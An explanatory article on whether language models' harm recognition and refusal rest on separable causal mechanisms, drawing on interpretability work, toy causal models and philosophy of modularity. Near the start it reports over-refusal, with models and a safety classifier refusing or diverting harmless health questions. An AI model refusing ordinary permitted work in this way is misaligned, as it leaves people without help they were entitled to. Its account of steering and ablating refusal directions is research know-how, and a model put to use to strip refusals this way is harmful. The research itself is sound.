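# Testing whether safety behaviors in neural networks rest on separable causal mechanisms

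## What it means for a safety behavior to have its own mechanism

Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests. Refusing is a safety behavior, meaning something a model does that limits harm, and so is recognizing that a request is harmful. Developers train these behaviors into a network that can already translate, summarize and explain, but they don't choose which parts of the network will produce them. A safety behavior may end up with its own parts, or it may use parts that the model also uses for everything else. To find out which, researchers use methods from causal modeling, the study of what happens to a system when someone changes one piece of it.

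The difference matters to a developer who wants such a model to stop refusing harmless medical questions but keep refusing dangerous ones. Such unnecessary refusals are common. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite harmful health requests into harmless ones that still look suspicious, then tested 30 models on them. On the hardest prompts, which at least ten of the models had refused, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B refused 81.1%, and Qwen-Plus refused 0.1%. High rates are partly a result of how these prompts were selected, so the differences between models are more informative.

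How difficult the developer's job is depends on what produces the refusals, which is sometimes a separate program. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 works alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and block them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets these classifiers to catch some requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when 500 health questions were entered during the model's first four days in public, the system diverted 48.6% of them to a less capable model. The study did not record whether that model then answered. One diverted question was "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?", although the same question about high blood pressure got a full answer. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and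 retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related diversions by about 85%, with dual-use topics such as virology still blocked. Because the classifier is separate from the main model, the block has its own mechanism, and the developer can retrain it without changing the main model's weights.

Medical refusals are harder to change when the model itself has learned to refuse, because there is no outside program to retrain. Safety training typically pairs harmful requests with refusals. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), the network then links refusal to the wording of those requests, including harmless wording, and later refuses innocent questions that share it. The developer has to change the network, and whether the change affects only medical refusals depends on how the network is put together.

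### Inside the network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The numbers the network computes in these layers for a particular input are its activations. The weights are numbers set during training and fixed afterward, and they determine how the network gets from one activation to the next. A researcher can therefore change an activation for a single run or a weight permanently.

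Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from layer ℓ−1 to layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

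h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The running sum h is the residual stream. Every component reads from it and writes to it, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless something in between cancels it. Because each component adds its output to the stream, a researcher can split the final result into contributions from individual components. It also means that the signals for refusal share the stream with all the others.

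A direction is a vector in activation space along which the network is thought to represent a concept. Projecting an activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the activation, which is called steering, strengthens the concept. Barez and colleagues warn that even if a direction steers a model toward or away from refusal, it may be only one of several structures, spread over many layers, that represent refusal.

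A circuit is a larger unit, made up of some of the network's components and the connections between them, that researchers say carries out one behavior.

### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables in which each is computed from its direct causes by its own equation. A neural network fits this description unusually well. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses a small example with an input X, two hidden layers and an output:

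H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

The input comes from outside the model and determines everything else, so the only randomness is in the choice of prompt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out the same correspondence for networks in general: hidden states, attention patterns and outputs are the variables, the functions inside the layers are the equations, and the computation graph is the causal graph. The causal model describes the network, whatever the network is computing. It does not imply that the network reasons about causes, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*.

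An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. In the example, the intervention do(H₂ = 0) replaces f₂ with the constant 0. f₃ still computes Y, but it now receives 0 as the value of H₂. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) states the general rule that the variables under intervention take constants as their equations, while every other variable keeps its equation. The two most common kinds of intervention in this field are ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes a component's signal, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input, such as a harmless version of the same prompt.

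In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to show how much each kind of evidence can support. If a researcher can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, this shows only that refusal is decodable there. An earlier layer might encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal, at least under the conditions of the test. This doesn't show that they are *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt. A stronger claim concerns a single case, for example that a particular change would have made the model refuse a request it complied with. Even if true, it can't be used to predict what happens on the next request without an account of how the network's parts fit together.

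When a network is treated as its own causal model, the architecture supplies variables such as "output of attention layer 12", but not "harm signal" or "refusal". Researchers have to propose those variables and then find them in the activations. Modularity, the property that an intervention on one variable disrupts only that variable's equation, becomes a serious question for these proposed variables.

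### Separable from what, and in what sense?

A mechanism is separable if someone can change it without changing the other mechanisms under study. A claim of separability is incomplete unless it names those other mechanisms.

One question is whether safety is separable from general ability, so that a developer could alter refusal without making the model worse at, say, summarizing a medical record. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found no distinct part of weight space that belongs to safety, which is some evidence against separability in the weights.

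The other question is whether the parts of safety, especially recognizing harm and refusing, are separable from each other. The evidence on this is more encouraging. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which comes after the formatting that closes the user's turn. At the earlier token, prompts grouped by whether they were harmful, and at the later one by whether the model was going to refuse. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused fell among the harmless prompts at the earlier token and among the refused prompts at the later one. If that holds for the developer's medical questions, the model represents them as harmless but refuses them anyway, and the fault is somewhere between the harm signal and the refusal.

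Recognition and refusal could be quite distinct from each other while both depend on mechanisms the model needs for ordinary work, so a yes to one question does not settle the other.

"Separable" also has three senses, and evidence for one is often offered as if it covered all of them.

Two mechanisms may sit in different places. In the multilingual model that *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines, the harm signal best separates harmful from harmless prompts at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal keeps growing into the late layers, from a size of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The directions of the harm signal and the refusal change are nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. The difference in depth is stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than the angle is, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions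 are also nearly perpendicular.

Mechanisms may also be separable by *manipulation*, meaning that an experimenter can change one and leave the other as it was. Zhao and colleagues steered models along the harm direction and the refusal direction on harmless requests, and both could produce refusals. They then appended a yes-or-no question to the request, in effect "Could this user prompt cause harm?" Steering along the harm direction changed the answer from no to yes, while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at no. This is better evidence than the clustering because it comes from interventions. It may not generalize, though. In the model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, a single push along the harm direction at layer 10 died out before it reached the output.

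Further training may change one mechanism without changing the other. Zhao and colleagues examined models after retraining had made them accept harmful instructions, and found that the internal signal the models use to recognize harm was largely unchanged.

A mechanism can be separate in one of these senses but not in another. Two directions in the same layer may share a location, involving all the same neurons, and still be manipulated independently. Conversely, Barez and colleagues point out that finding a mechanism, and even confirming it by intervention, does not guarantee control over the behavior. Training is the least predictable of the three, since it adjusts many weights at once in whatever way lowers the error, and may disturb a component that a careful intervention would have spared. A developer who plans to steer the model while it runs needs independence under manipulation, while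 one who plans to retrain it needs independence under training, and evidence about location cannot substitute for either.

### A toy model

A model small enough to work out by hand makes these distinctions exact. It has two inputs. X is 1 if the prompt contains a harmful request and 0 if it does not, and T stands for the task content, the value of whatever else there is to do with the prompt. The rest follows from five equations:

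- Harm signal: H = X
- Main refusal route: A = H
- Backup refusal route: B = H(1 − A)
- Refusal: R = A + B
- Usefulness: U = T + eH

The harm signal is always correct, unlike any real one. The main route, A, copies it. The backup route is active only when harm is present and A is inactive, so it stays at 0 unless something interferes with A. The backup route is modeled on self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues observed when they ablated one attention layer of a language model and a later layer partly compensated.

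The number e measures entanglement, or how much usefulness depends on the harm signal. For example, a forum moderator who asks a model to sort abusive messages from harmless ones relies on the same recognition of harm that triggers refusals. U describes how useful the rest of the computation could be, and leaves out the usefulness lost when a refused request gets no answer.

Now remove the harm signal by setting H to 0, on a prompt with X = 1. Intact, the model has H = 1, A = 1, B = 0 and R = 1. With H removed, A, B and R are all 0, whatever the value of e. Usefulness is where e makes a difference:

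| Entanglement | U with H intact | U with H removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0 | T | T | 0 |
| e = 0.5 | T + 0.5 | T | 0.5 |

The harm signal is separable from usefulness when e = 0 but not when e = 0.5. On a harmless prompt, removing the signal causes no loss in either case, because H is already 0. A researcher who tested the removal only on harmless prompts would therefore conclude that e was 0 even when it was 0.5.

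The equations also reproduce the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found. On a harmless prompt, setting H to 1 switches the harm signal to "harmful" and makes the model refuse. Setting R to 1 instead makes the model refuse while H stays at 0. Refusal can change without recognition because R does not feed into H, but changing H also changes R. When e = 0.5, setting H also changes U, whereas setting R directly does not. In this model, safety is therefore separable from usefulness at the point of refusal but not at the point of recognition.

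### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Two unrelated ideas share this name, and both bear on the tests.

Causal faithfulness is the assumption that every causal connection in a system shows up as a statistical dependence in the data it produces. The toy model violates this assumption because H influences B both directly and through A, and the two influences cancel exactly. On a harmless prompt, B = 0 · (1 − 0) = 0, and on a harmful one, B = 1 · (1 − 1) = 0. Even a million ordinary runs would show no dependence between H and B, although H is a direct cause of B.

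Circuit faithfulness measures how good an explanation a circuit is by how closely the circuit, run on its own, reproduces the whole model's behavior. Under the usual standard, as Barez and colleagues describe it, a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on a chosen set of prompts. Asiaee defines a related quantity, fidelity, as 1 minus the average disagreement between the explanation and the model over a stated range of inputs and interventions.

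A circuit can score perfectly on circuit faithfulness in a system where causal faithfulness fails. Suppose we remove the backup route from the toy model and keep only the chain from X through H and A to R. On every ordinary prompt, this circuit refuses exactly when the full model does, so its circuit faithfulness is 100%, even though it omits half of the refusal machinery. A test reveals the omission only if it includes runs in which A is silenced, which is why Asiaee's insistence on stating the interventions is useful here.

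## The independent causal mechanisms principle and whether trained networks satisfy it

The independent causal mechanisms principle is the claim that a system's mechanisms neither influence nor carry information about one another. Researchers proposed it for processes in the world, such as weather and disease, where it helps them work out what causes what. If trained networks satisfied it too, developers would have a general reason to expect that changing the refusal mechanism would not change the others.

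### What the principle requires

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write the joint distribution of a system's variables as a product with one factor per variable:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

A variable's parents are its direct causes, so each factor is a mechanism. Under the principle, changing one factor must not change the others, and knowing some of them must give no information about the rest.

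Their example is a set of weather stations, where altitude is a cause of average temperature. Austria and Switzerland have their stations at different heights, so p(altitude) differs between the two countries. The other factor, p(temperature | altitude), should be nearly the same in both, because it describes how air cools with height. Someone who factors the data the other way round, into p(temperature) and p(altitude | temperature), finds nothing that carries over. Some invented numbers show why:

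| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stations that are high | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Chance of cold at a high station | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance of cold at a low station | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share of stations that are cold | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Chance that a cold station is high | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The countries differ only in where the stations are placed, yet both reversed quantities (the last two rows) change. Altitude and temperature remain correlated throughout. The principle allows this because it requires only that the mechanisms be independent, however strongly the variables depend on each other.

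Schölkopf and colleagues generalize the pattern into the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis: a small change in a distribution usually affects only a few factors of the causal factorization, but may affect every factor of a non-causal one. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) uses this hypothesis to score candidate causal graphs, and proves that the score finds the right graph with high probability if the hypothesis is true. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) still assumes the hypothesis, by giving each mechanism a low prior probability of changing.

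### Information as description length

The demand about information is hard to state in ordinary statistics, because a mechanism is usually one fixed function and not a random quantity. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, use description length instead. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In their version of the principle, the shortest description of the joint distribution is as long as the shortest descriptions of the mechanisms added together, up to a constant:

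K(p(x₁, …, xₙ)) = Σᵢ K(p(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ))

If the joint description is shorter than the sum, the mechanisms have something in common, which the joint description has to state only once.

Suppose X is −1 or 1 with equal chance, and Y follows a bell curve of width σ centered at μ − λ when X is −1 and at μ + λ when X is 1. In the causal direction, p(X) has no free parameters and p(Y | X) is described by μ, λ and σ, so the two descriptions share no parameters. In the reverse direction, p(Y) is a curve with two humps, described by μ, λ and σ, and p(X | Y) is an S-shaped curve whose midpoint is μ and whose steepness depends on λ/σ². Both descriptions specify μ and λ/σ², so a joint description is shorter because it specifies each only once. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore reject the hypothesis that Y causes X.

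They picture a cause as a source that emits values and a mechanism as a machine that processes them. If the descriptions of the source and the machine overlap, something besides the values that pass between them must connect their designs, perhaps an engineer who built both.

The two refusal routes in the toy model overlap in this way. Write the main route as A = gH and the backup as B = H(k − A). On a harmful prompt B equals k − g, so the backup is silent only if k = g. If both numbers were 0.7316, a joint description would need to state that number only once, and would therefore be shorter than two separate descriptions, which is evidence that the routes are not independent. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) notes that the algorithmic principle rules out such mutual adjustment, and that researchers have therefore used it to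 justify the assumption of causal faithfulness. In the original toy model, however, k and g are both 1, and a match is weak evidence when the shared value takes so little program to write down. Janzing and Schölkopf make the same point with an example in which two people each write down the same thousand binary digits. The match suggests that they communicated, unless the digits are those of π, which each person could have computed alone.

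### Computable substitutes

No program can compute K in general, so a researcher who fails to find a short program linking two mechanisms has not shown that none exists. Finding one doesn't prove that the mechanisms are dependent either, because each might have a short description of its own that the researcher missed, just as the digits of π look random but can be generated by a short program. With natural data, researchers also don't know the true distribution exactly. This problem largely disappears for a network, because its weights are stored in a file.

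Researchers test for particular kinds of match instead of using K. An older criterion checks that a function is not especially steep where its inputs are most common. In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) show that this criterion fails when the causes are hidden. One can recode hidden inputs so that they are evenly spread, and any function then passes the check.

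Their own criterion compares the causes' effects with each other. At a party, several people talk and several microphones record the mixture. Each speaker affects the recording through their position in the room, and independence means that the speakers did not arrange their positions to suit one another or the microphones. If f is the function from sources s₁, …, sₙ to recordings, the vector ∂f/∂sᵢ describes how the recordings shift when source i changes slightly. These vectors are the columns of the Jacobian matrix J. Gresele and colleagues require them to be perpendicular, and measure the violation by

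c = Σᵢ log ‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖ − log |det J|

which is zero when all columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. For two sources whose effects meet at an angle θ, c is −log sin θ, which comes to 0 at 90 degrees and about 0.35 at 45.

Unlike K, c can be calculated, but its value is easy to misinterpret. Gresele and colleagues found that c grew with depth in randomly generated, untrained networks of two, three and four layers. A positive value in a trained network may therefore not result from training. A value near zero is also weak evidence, because chance alone can produce it in so many dimensions, just as it can produce the right angle between the harm and refusal directions.

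Matthes, Han and Shen (2026), in *Mechanistic Independence*, point out that mechanisms have no universal notion of independence comparable to statistical independence for variables. They set out a family of criteria that can disagree. One requires two factors to act on entirely different outputs, such as separate sets of pixels in an image. Suppose one factor changes two outputs by (1, 1) and another changes them by (1, −1). These effects are perpendicular, so the factors pass the test of Gresele and colleagues, but they fail this one because both factors change both outputs. Anyone claiming that a network's mechanisms are independent therefore has to say which criterion they are using.

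### Why one network is a sample of one

Statistics can handle the independence of mechanisms after all if there are many versions of the system to compare. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) uses exchangeable data, whose probability doesn't depend on their order, such as data on the patients of one hospital. Each patient has a symptom X, which is a cause of the doctor's diagnosis Y. Hospitals differ in which symptoms are common (θ) and in how their doctors diagnose (ψ).

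For an endless sequence of such pairs with yes-or-no values, the theorem has two conditions. The pairs must be exchangeable. And once the symptoms of the first n patients are known, their diagnoses must be independent of the next patient's symptom. The probability of the data then has the form

P(x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ ∏ₙ p(yₙ | xₙ, ψ) p(xₙ | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ)

Each mechanism has its own quantity, θ or ψ. The two are statistically independent because they have separate distributions, μ and ν. For example, knowing a hospital's mix of symptoms doesn't help predict its doctors' habits.

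θ and ψ are constant within a single hospital, so testing whether they are independent requires data from many hospitals, no matter how many patients each one has. Guo and colleagues ran simulations with 100 to 4,000 environments and two samples from each. Their method's accuracy at finding the direction of causation converged to 100% as the number of environments grew. They generated 10,000 environments for graphs of three variables and 100,000 for graphs of four.

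A single trained network can't show whether its refusal mechanism is statistically independent of its summarizing mechanism, just as one person's height and income can't show whether the two are correlated. A researcher would need many separately trained networks and would have to find the same mechanisms in each, which is hard because variables such as the harm signal come without labels. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* that when the causal variables are hidden, as they are here, the invariance of mechanisms is not enough to identify them.

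### One loss for all the parts

The principle is plausible in nature because nobody adjusts the mechanisms to each other. For example, no one placed Austria's weather stations to suit the physics of air. Training, however, adjusts a network's parts to each other, which corresponds to Janzing and Schölkopf's case of one engineer building every machine. It updates every weight to reduce a single loss, the number that measures how wrong the output is, and each update depends on the current values of the other weights.

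Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*, show what this can do in a very small case. Two layers each multiply their input by one number, a and b, and training has to make the product ab equal a target c. If c = 1, the pairs (4, 0.25), (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) all fit perfectly. Let δ be the current error, c − ab, and η the step size. One training step replaces a with a + ηδb and b with b + ηδa, and a line of algebra gives

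new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²δ²) × old (a² − b²)

With a constant target, the error goes to zero, so a and b stay near the values that first fit it. With a noisy target, which is usual when each step uses different training examples, the error never stays at zero, and the gap between a² and b² keeps shrinking until a and b are about equal and you can infer b from a.

With several signals, we can measure the damage to independence. Besserve and colleagues divide the average of a²b² by the product of the averages of a² and b², which gives 1 when the two layers are unrelated. For four signals with a = (1, 1, 3, 3) and b = (1, 3, 1, 3), the ratio is 25/(5 × 5) = 1. After the drift, both layers hold the square roots of the products ab, so their squares are (1, 3, 3, 9) and the ratio is 25/(4 × 4), or about 1.56. The products themselves are the same as before, so the change doesn't show in the network's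 ordinary behavior.

The evidence from larger networks is mixed. Besserve and colleagues trained a network to generate pictures of faces and computed a similar ratio for its layers. In the half that draws the faces, the values clustered near 1. They also stretched the signals horizontally by 50%, in one hidden layer at a time. At an intermediate layer, this moved the eyes apart and mostly kept each eye's shape, as expected if a separate mechanism controls spacing. At a finer layer, it produced artifacts, which got worse after 40,000 more training steps. A penalty for dependence between layers limited the artifacts. These results show that joint training can make mechanisms dependent on each other, but they come from small image generators and leave open how much this happens in a language model.

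Mechanisms that share information can sometimes still be changed separately. Two machines built from one blueprint carry complete information about each other, but someone can smash one and leave the other running. Similarly, if a backup refusal route duplicated the main one, their descriptions would overlap almost entirely, but a researcher could ablate either route alone. Transformers contain an extreme case of overlap, since they apply the same weights at every token position. Janzing and Schölkopf discuss the equivalent in time series whose rule never changes, and write that the independence of mechanisms "fails spectacularly" there. In a transformer, a researcher can still intervene on the activation at one position, but can't edit the shared weights for that position alone. Whether overlap is a problem therefore depends on the kind of change the developer wants to make.

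### Goals that vary separately

Training might also make a network's parts more separate. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon evolved simulated networks through random changes and selection. They call a network modular if its design divides into nearly independent units, a narrower idea than modularity under intervention. But according to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, simulations with a constant goal usually produce non-modular networks, and even an initially modular network soon gains connections that improve its performance and make the modules less distinct.

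The outcome was different when the goal kept switching between combinations of the same sub-goals. For example, a circuit might have to make two comparisons and output whether both are true in one period, then whether at least one is true in the next. The comparisons stay useful after every switch, and only the way of combining them changes. Under such goals, the networks evolved a module for each sub-goal and quickly rewired the connections between modules after a switch. Kashtan and Alon suggest that the switching leads the population to a region where good solutions to all the goals lie close together.

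The effect does not always appear. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* alternated the targets in a model of gene networks and found no increase in modularity at any setting, even in a variant where only half of the relevant genes took part. Presenting goals one after another is also unlike language model training, which mixes many tasks together. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* is a closer parallel. In its model, one genotype has to produce different patterns of gene activity under different conditions, and modularity arises because it stops new patterns from interfering with old ones.

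If something similar happens under gradient descent, whether mechanisms separate depends on which behaviors vary separately in the training data. A model needs to recognize harm to refuse harmful requests, sort abusive posts, and explain why a mixture of chemicals is dangerous. It also refuses harmless requests that are beyond its abilities. This variety favors separate parts for recognizing harm and for refusing, which fits what Zhao and colleagues found. It gives no reason to expect one recognition mechanism for refusing and another for sorting posts, because both tasks have the same sub-goal. In the toy model, e represents this kind of sharing.

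Safety data that always pair harmful wording with refusal remove some of this variety and make the result harder to check. Joshi and colleagues observe that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases in which one changes and the other doesn't. The same applies to harm and refusal, so a useful test set needs harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

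### What researchers can measure in a network

There are reasons to expect both dependence and independence, so each network has to be measured. One can measure dependence between the parameters of two parts, as in the search for a distinct safety subspace in weight space and the ratio that Besserve and colleagues use.

Such measurements need to exclude a trivial kind of dependence. Doubling one layer's multiplier, a, and halving the next layer's, b, leaves the output unchanged. Across many training runs that all reach ab = 1, a determines b exactly, but only because the split between them is arbitrary. This rescaling can change raw correlations between weights, but the ratio stays the same when all of a is multiplied by 2 and all of b is divided by 2.

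The other measurement, which follows from the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, is to retrain one part and see whether another changes. According to *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024), a shift requires adapting only part of a causal factorization but retuning all of a non-causal one. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019) applies the same idea by using the speed of adaptation as a training signal, since a model with the right factors has little to relearn.

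The researcher has to compare mechanisms, not just activations. Suppose retraining weakens the toy model's main refusal route from A = H to A = 0.5H. On a harmful prompt, the backup route, B = H(1 − A), then outputs 0.5 instead of 0, even though its equation hasn't changed. To confirm that the equation is the same, the researcher has to feed the backup route the same values of H and A before and after retraining and compare the outputs.

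Two mechanisms may still be separable even if the equation itself changes. When every weight is free to move, training may alter the harm signal only because doing so is one of several ways to lower the loss. The researcher can check this by repeating the retraining with the harm signal's weights frozen. If the model reaches the same refusal behavior, the earlier change was avoidable and the developer can keep those weights frozen. If the model falls short no matter how long it trains, the new behavior probably requires a change in the harm signal too.

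## Modularity as a criterion, and the level at which a network can fail it

Modularity is a weaker requirement than the independent causal mechanisms principle and closer to what a developer needs. For instance, duplicate refusal routes violate the principle but can still be modular. Modularity is also easier to check, because a researcher needs only one network and can intervene on it as often as they like.

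### Two conditions and a mousetrap

The philosopher James Woodward defined modularity in 2008 for systems of equations in which the variable on the left depends on the variables on the right. Boone, in *Robustness and Modularity*, quotes the definition, which has two conditions:

- Each equation continues to hold under some range of interventions on its right-hand variables.
- For each equation, it is possible to intervene on the left-hand variable in a way that disrupts only that equation and leaves the others unchanged.

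Boone's example is a snap mousetrap. Someone sets it by pulling a hammer back against a spring and laying a holding bar over it, with a catch to keep the bar in place. When a mouse trips the catch, the hammer slams down. Two equations describe the trap:

Y₁ = aX₁ + bX₂ + U

Z = cY₁ + dY₂ + V

X₁ and X₂ are the positions of the catch and the bar, Y₁ is the hammer's starting position, Y₂ is the strength of the spring, and Z is the force of the blow. U and V stand for omitted causes. Substituting the first equation into the second gives what economists call the reduced form:

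Z = acX₁ + bcX₂ + dY₂ + (cU + V)

The two descriptions agree as long as nobody touches the hammer. Take a = b = 1, c = 2, d = 3 and U = V = 0, with the catch at 1, the bar at 2 and a spring of strength 1. The hammer then starts at 3, and the force is 9 on either description. They part ways if someone pulls the hammer to 5 by hand and holds it there:

| | Force from the two equations | Force from the reduced form |
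|---|---|---|
| Trap set normally | 9 | 9 |
| Hammer held at 5 | 13 | 9 |
| Hammer held at 5, catch moved from 1 to 2 | 13 | 11 |

The reduced form has no term for the hammer, so it implies that only the catch, the bar and the spring can change the force. Boone concludes that at most one of the two descriptions is causally correct, even though they are algebraically equivalent. The statement "harmful prompts lead to refusals" is a reduced form in the same sense. It may be accurate for every prompt and still not show what happens when someone changes the harm signal inside the network.

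Modularity would fail if pulling the hammer back also changed d, the effect of the spring on the force. Nobody could then separate the hammer's contribution from the spring's. Boone distinguishes this failure from a hidden link by which the hammer's position alters the spring's strength. Such a link would only mean that the causal diagram is missing an arrow, which can be added. A researcher who changes one part of a network and sees an unexpected change elsewhere has to consider both explanations.

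### Is modularity part of what causation means?

Woodward's definition grew out of work with another philosopher, Daniel Hausman. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defended the rule that, once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn nothing more from the variable about anything except its own effects. Using modularity as a premise, they argued that anyone who thinks of causes as means of manipulating their effects is already committed to this rule. Boone notes that supporters of this approach have at times described modularity as intrinsic to the concept of causality. If that were right, the question about safety behaviors would be partly settled in advance, because any genuine mechanism for refusal would have to be separately changeable.

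Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that causal systems need not be modular, and often aren't. In a toaster, the heat eventually releases a lever, which pushes the toast rack open and also breaks the electrical circuit. Bolts hold the rack to the lever, so the lever fully determines how the rack moves, and nothing inside a working toaster can move the rack independently of the lever. Yet the lever clearly causes the rack to move. One could object that the bolts are also a cause, since removing them would free the rack. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of what makes this the toaster under study, so they explain why its causal laws hold rather than acting as causes within those laws.

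Cartwright also imagines a bomb that nobody can defuse and a device that works only in a vacuum, sealed so that nobody can reach one part of the chain inside without affecting all of it. If modularity is part of the meaning of causation, either such devices are impossible or what happens inside them is not causation. Hausman defends modularity by arguing that different effects are open to different disturbances, so something should always be able to affect one and not another. Cartwright answers that disturbances often break the relation between cause and effect altogether, whereas modularity requires a way to give the effect any value in its range.

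These objections apply to one version of modularity, in which every effect has its own cause within the existing system. Cartwright sets aside another version, in which someone replaces the law for one effect and keeps all the other laws. The difference matters in practice for language models. A researcher with access to a network can replace any of its functions with a constant, but a user can only write prompts, and there may be no prompt that changes only the harm signal.

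Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, acknowledged that further criticism from Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument, and rebuilt it without accepting all of the objections. Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, found the new argument invalid as stated and its conclusion weaker than the rule they wanted. Steel thought a reformulated notion of modularity could make the argument valid, but doubted that the result would offer much new insight. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, also called the proof invalid, and pointed out that its premise is only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test. It doesn't follow that every causal relation can be tested that way, and the causal relations in the toaster can't be.

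Cartwright has the stronger argument, at least in denying that modularity is universal. Modularity is still useful to researchers. If it is an empirical property that only some systems have, a network can fail a test for it, so passing the test is informative. Boone, who defends modularity against Mitchell's argument from gene knockouts, likewise values it as a guide to investigation.

Causal inference also survives where modularity fails. Suppose an experimenter can change a cause only by a push that also affects the outcome by another route. If each push raises the cause by b and adds k to the outcome by the other route, then in a linear system

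effect of the cause = (total change in outcome − k) / b

For example, if a push raises a model's harm signal by 2 and its tendency to refuse by 0.5, and 0.1 of the increase in refusal comes from an accidental change in topic, the harm signal's effect is 0.4/2, or 0.2 per unit. Modularity is the case in which k = 0, and Cartwright stresses that an experimenter has to know that k is 0 just as they would have to know any other value. In drug trials, researchers give the control group a treatment that looks the same, so that the psychological effects of being treated balance out. The nearest equivalent for a network is a push of equal size in an unrelated direction. This is a rougher control, because networks aren't linear and the two effects may not simply add.

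### Activations, concepts and weights

Every network is modular at the level of single activations, because overwriting an activation doesn't change the weights, so every later function stays the same. This is true even of a network with random weights.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) defines modularity algebraically. If two interventions set different variables, their order doesn't matter, and if they set the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier. Individual activations, perpendicular directions and whole attention heads all qualify as separable components in this sense. So if a researcher reports that they can set a refusal direction without setting a perpendicular harm direction, the same is true of any two perpendicular directions, meaningful or not. The paper treats whether a particular way of dividing up the network is useful as a hypothesis that experiments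 can refute.

Modularity stops being automatic when the variables are ones that a researcher has proposed, such as "harm recognized". A second toy model shows how it can fail. Let x be 1 if a request is harmful and m be 1 if it is about medicine. Two neurons, p and q, mix these facts, and two outputs, refusal R and a medical disclaimer D, unmix them:

p = x + m, q = x − m

R = (p + q)/2, D = (p − q)/2

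| Prompt | p | q | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, not medical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, medical | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful, not medical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful, medical | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron p averages 1.5 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on harmless ones, so a researcher might label it "harm recognized". But raising p by 1 raises both refusal and the disclaimer by 0.5, even though the topic of the prompt hasn't changed. This breaks the researcher's equation, in which the disclaimer depends only on the topic, while the equations for the neurons and outputs all still hold.

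A better choice of variables fixes this. Let s = (p + q)/2 and t = (p − q)/2, so that s = x and t = m. Raising s by 1 while holding t fixed raises both p and q by 1, which changes refusal but not the disclaimer. The same network is therefore modular when described by s and t but not when described by p and q.

Sometimes no choice of variables can separate two mechanisms. Suppose the network also uses s to sort abusive posts. A researcher might propose two variables, "harm recognized for refusing" and "harm recognized for sorting", but no setting of the activations makes one of them 1 and the other 0. Merging them into one variable with two effects makes the model modular again. The merged model also shows that a developer who wants to change only refusal has to do so after the point where the two paths divide.

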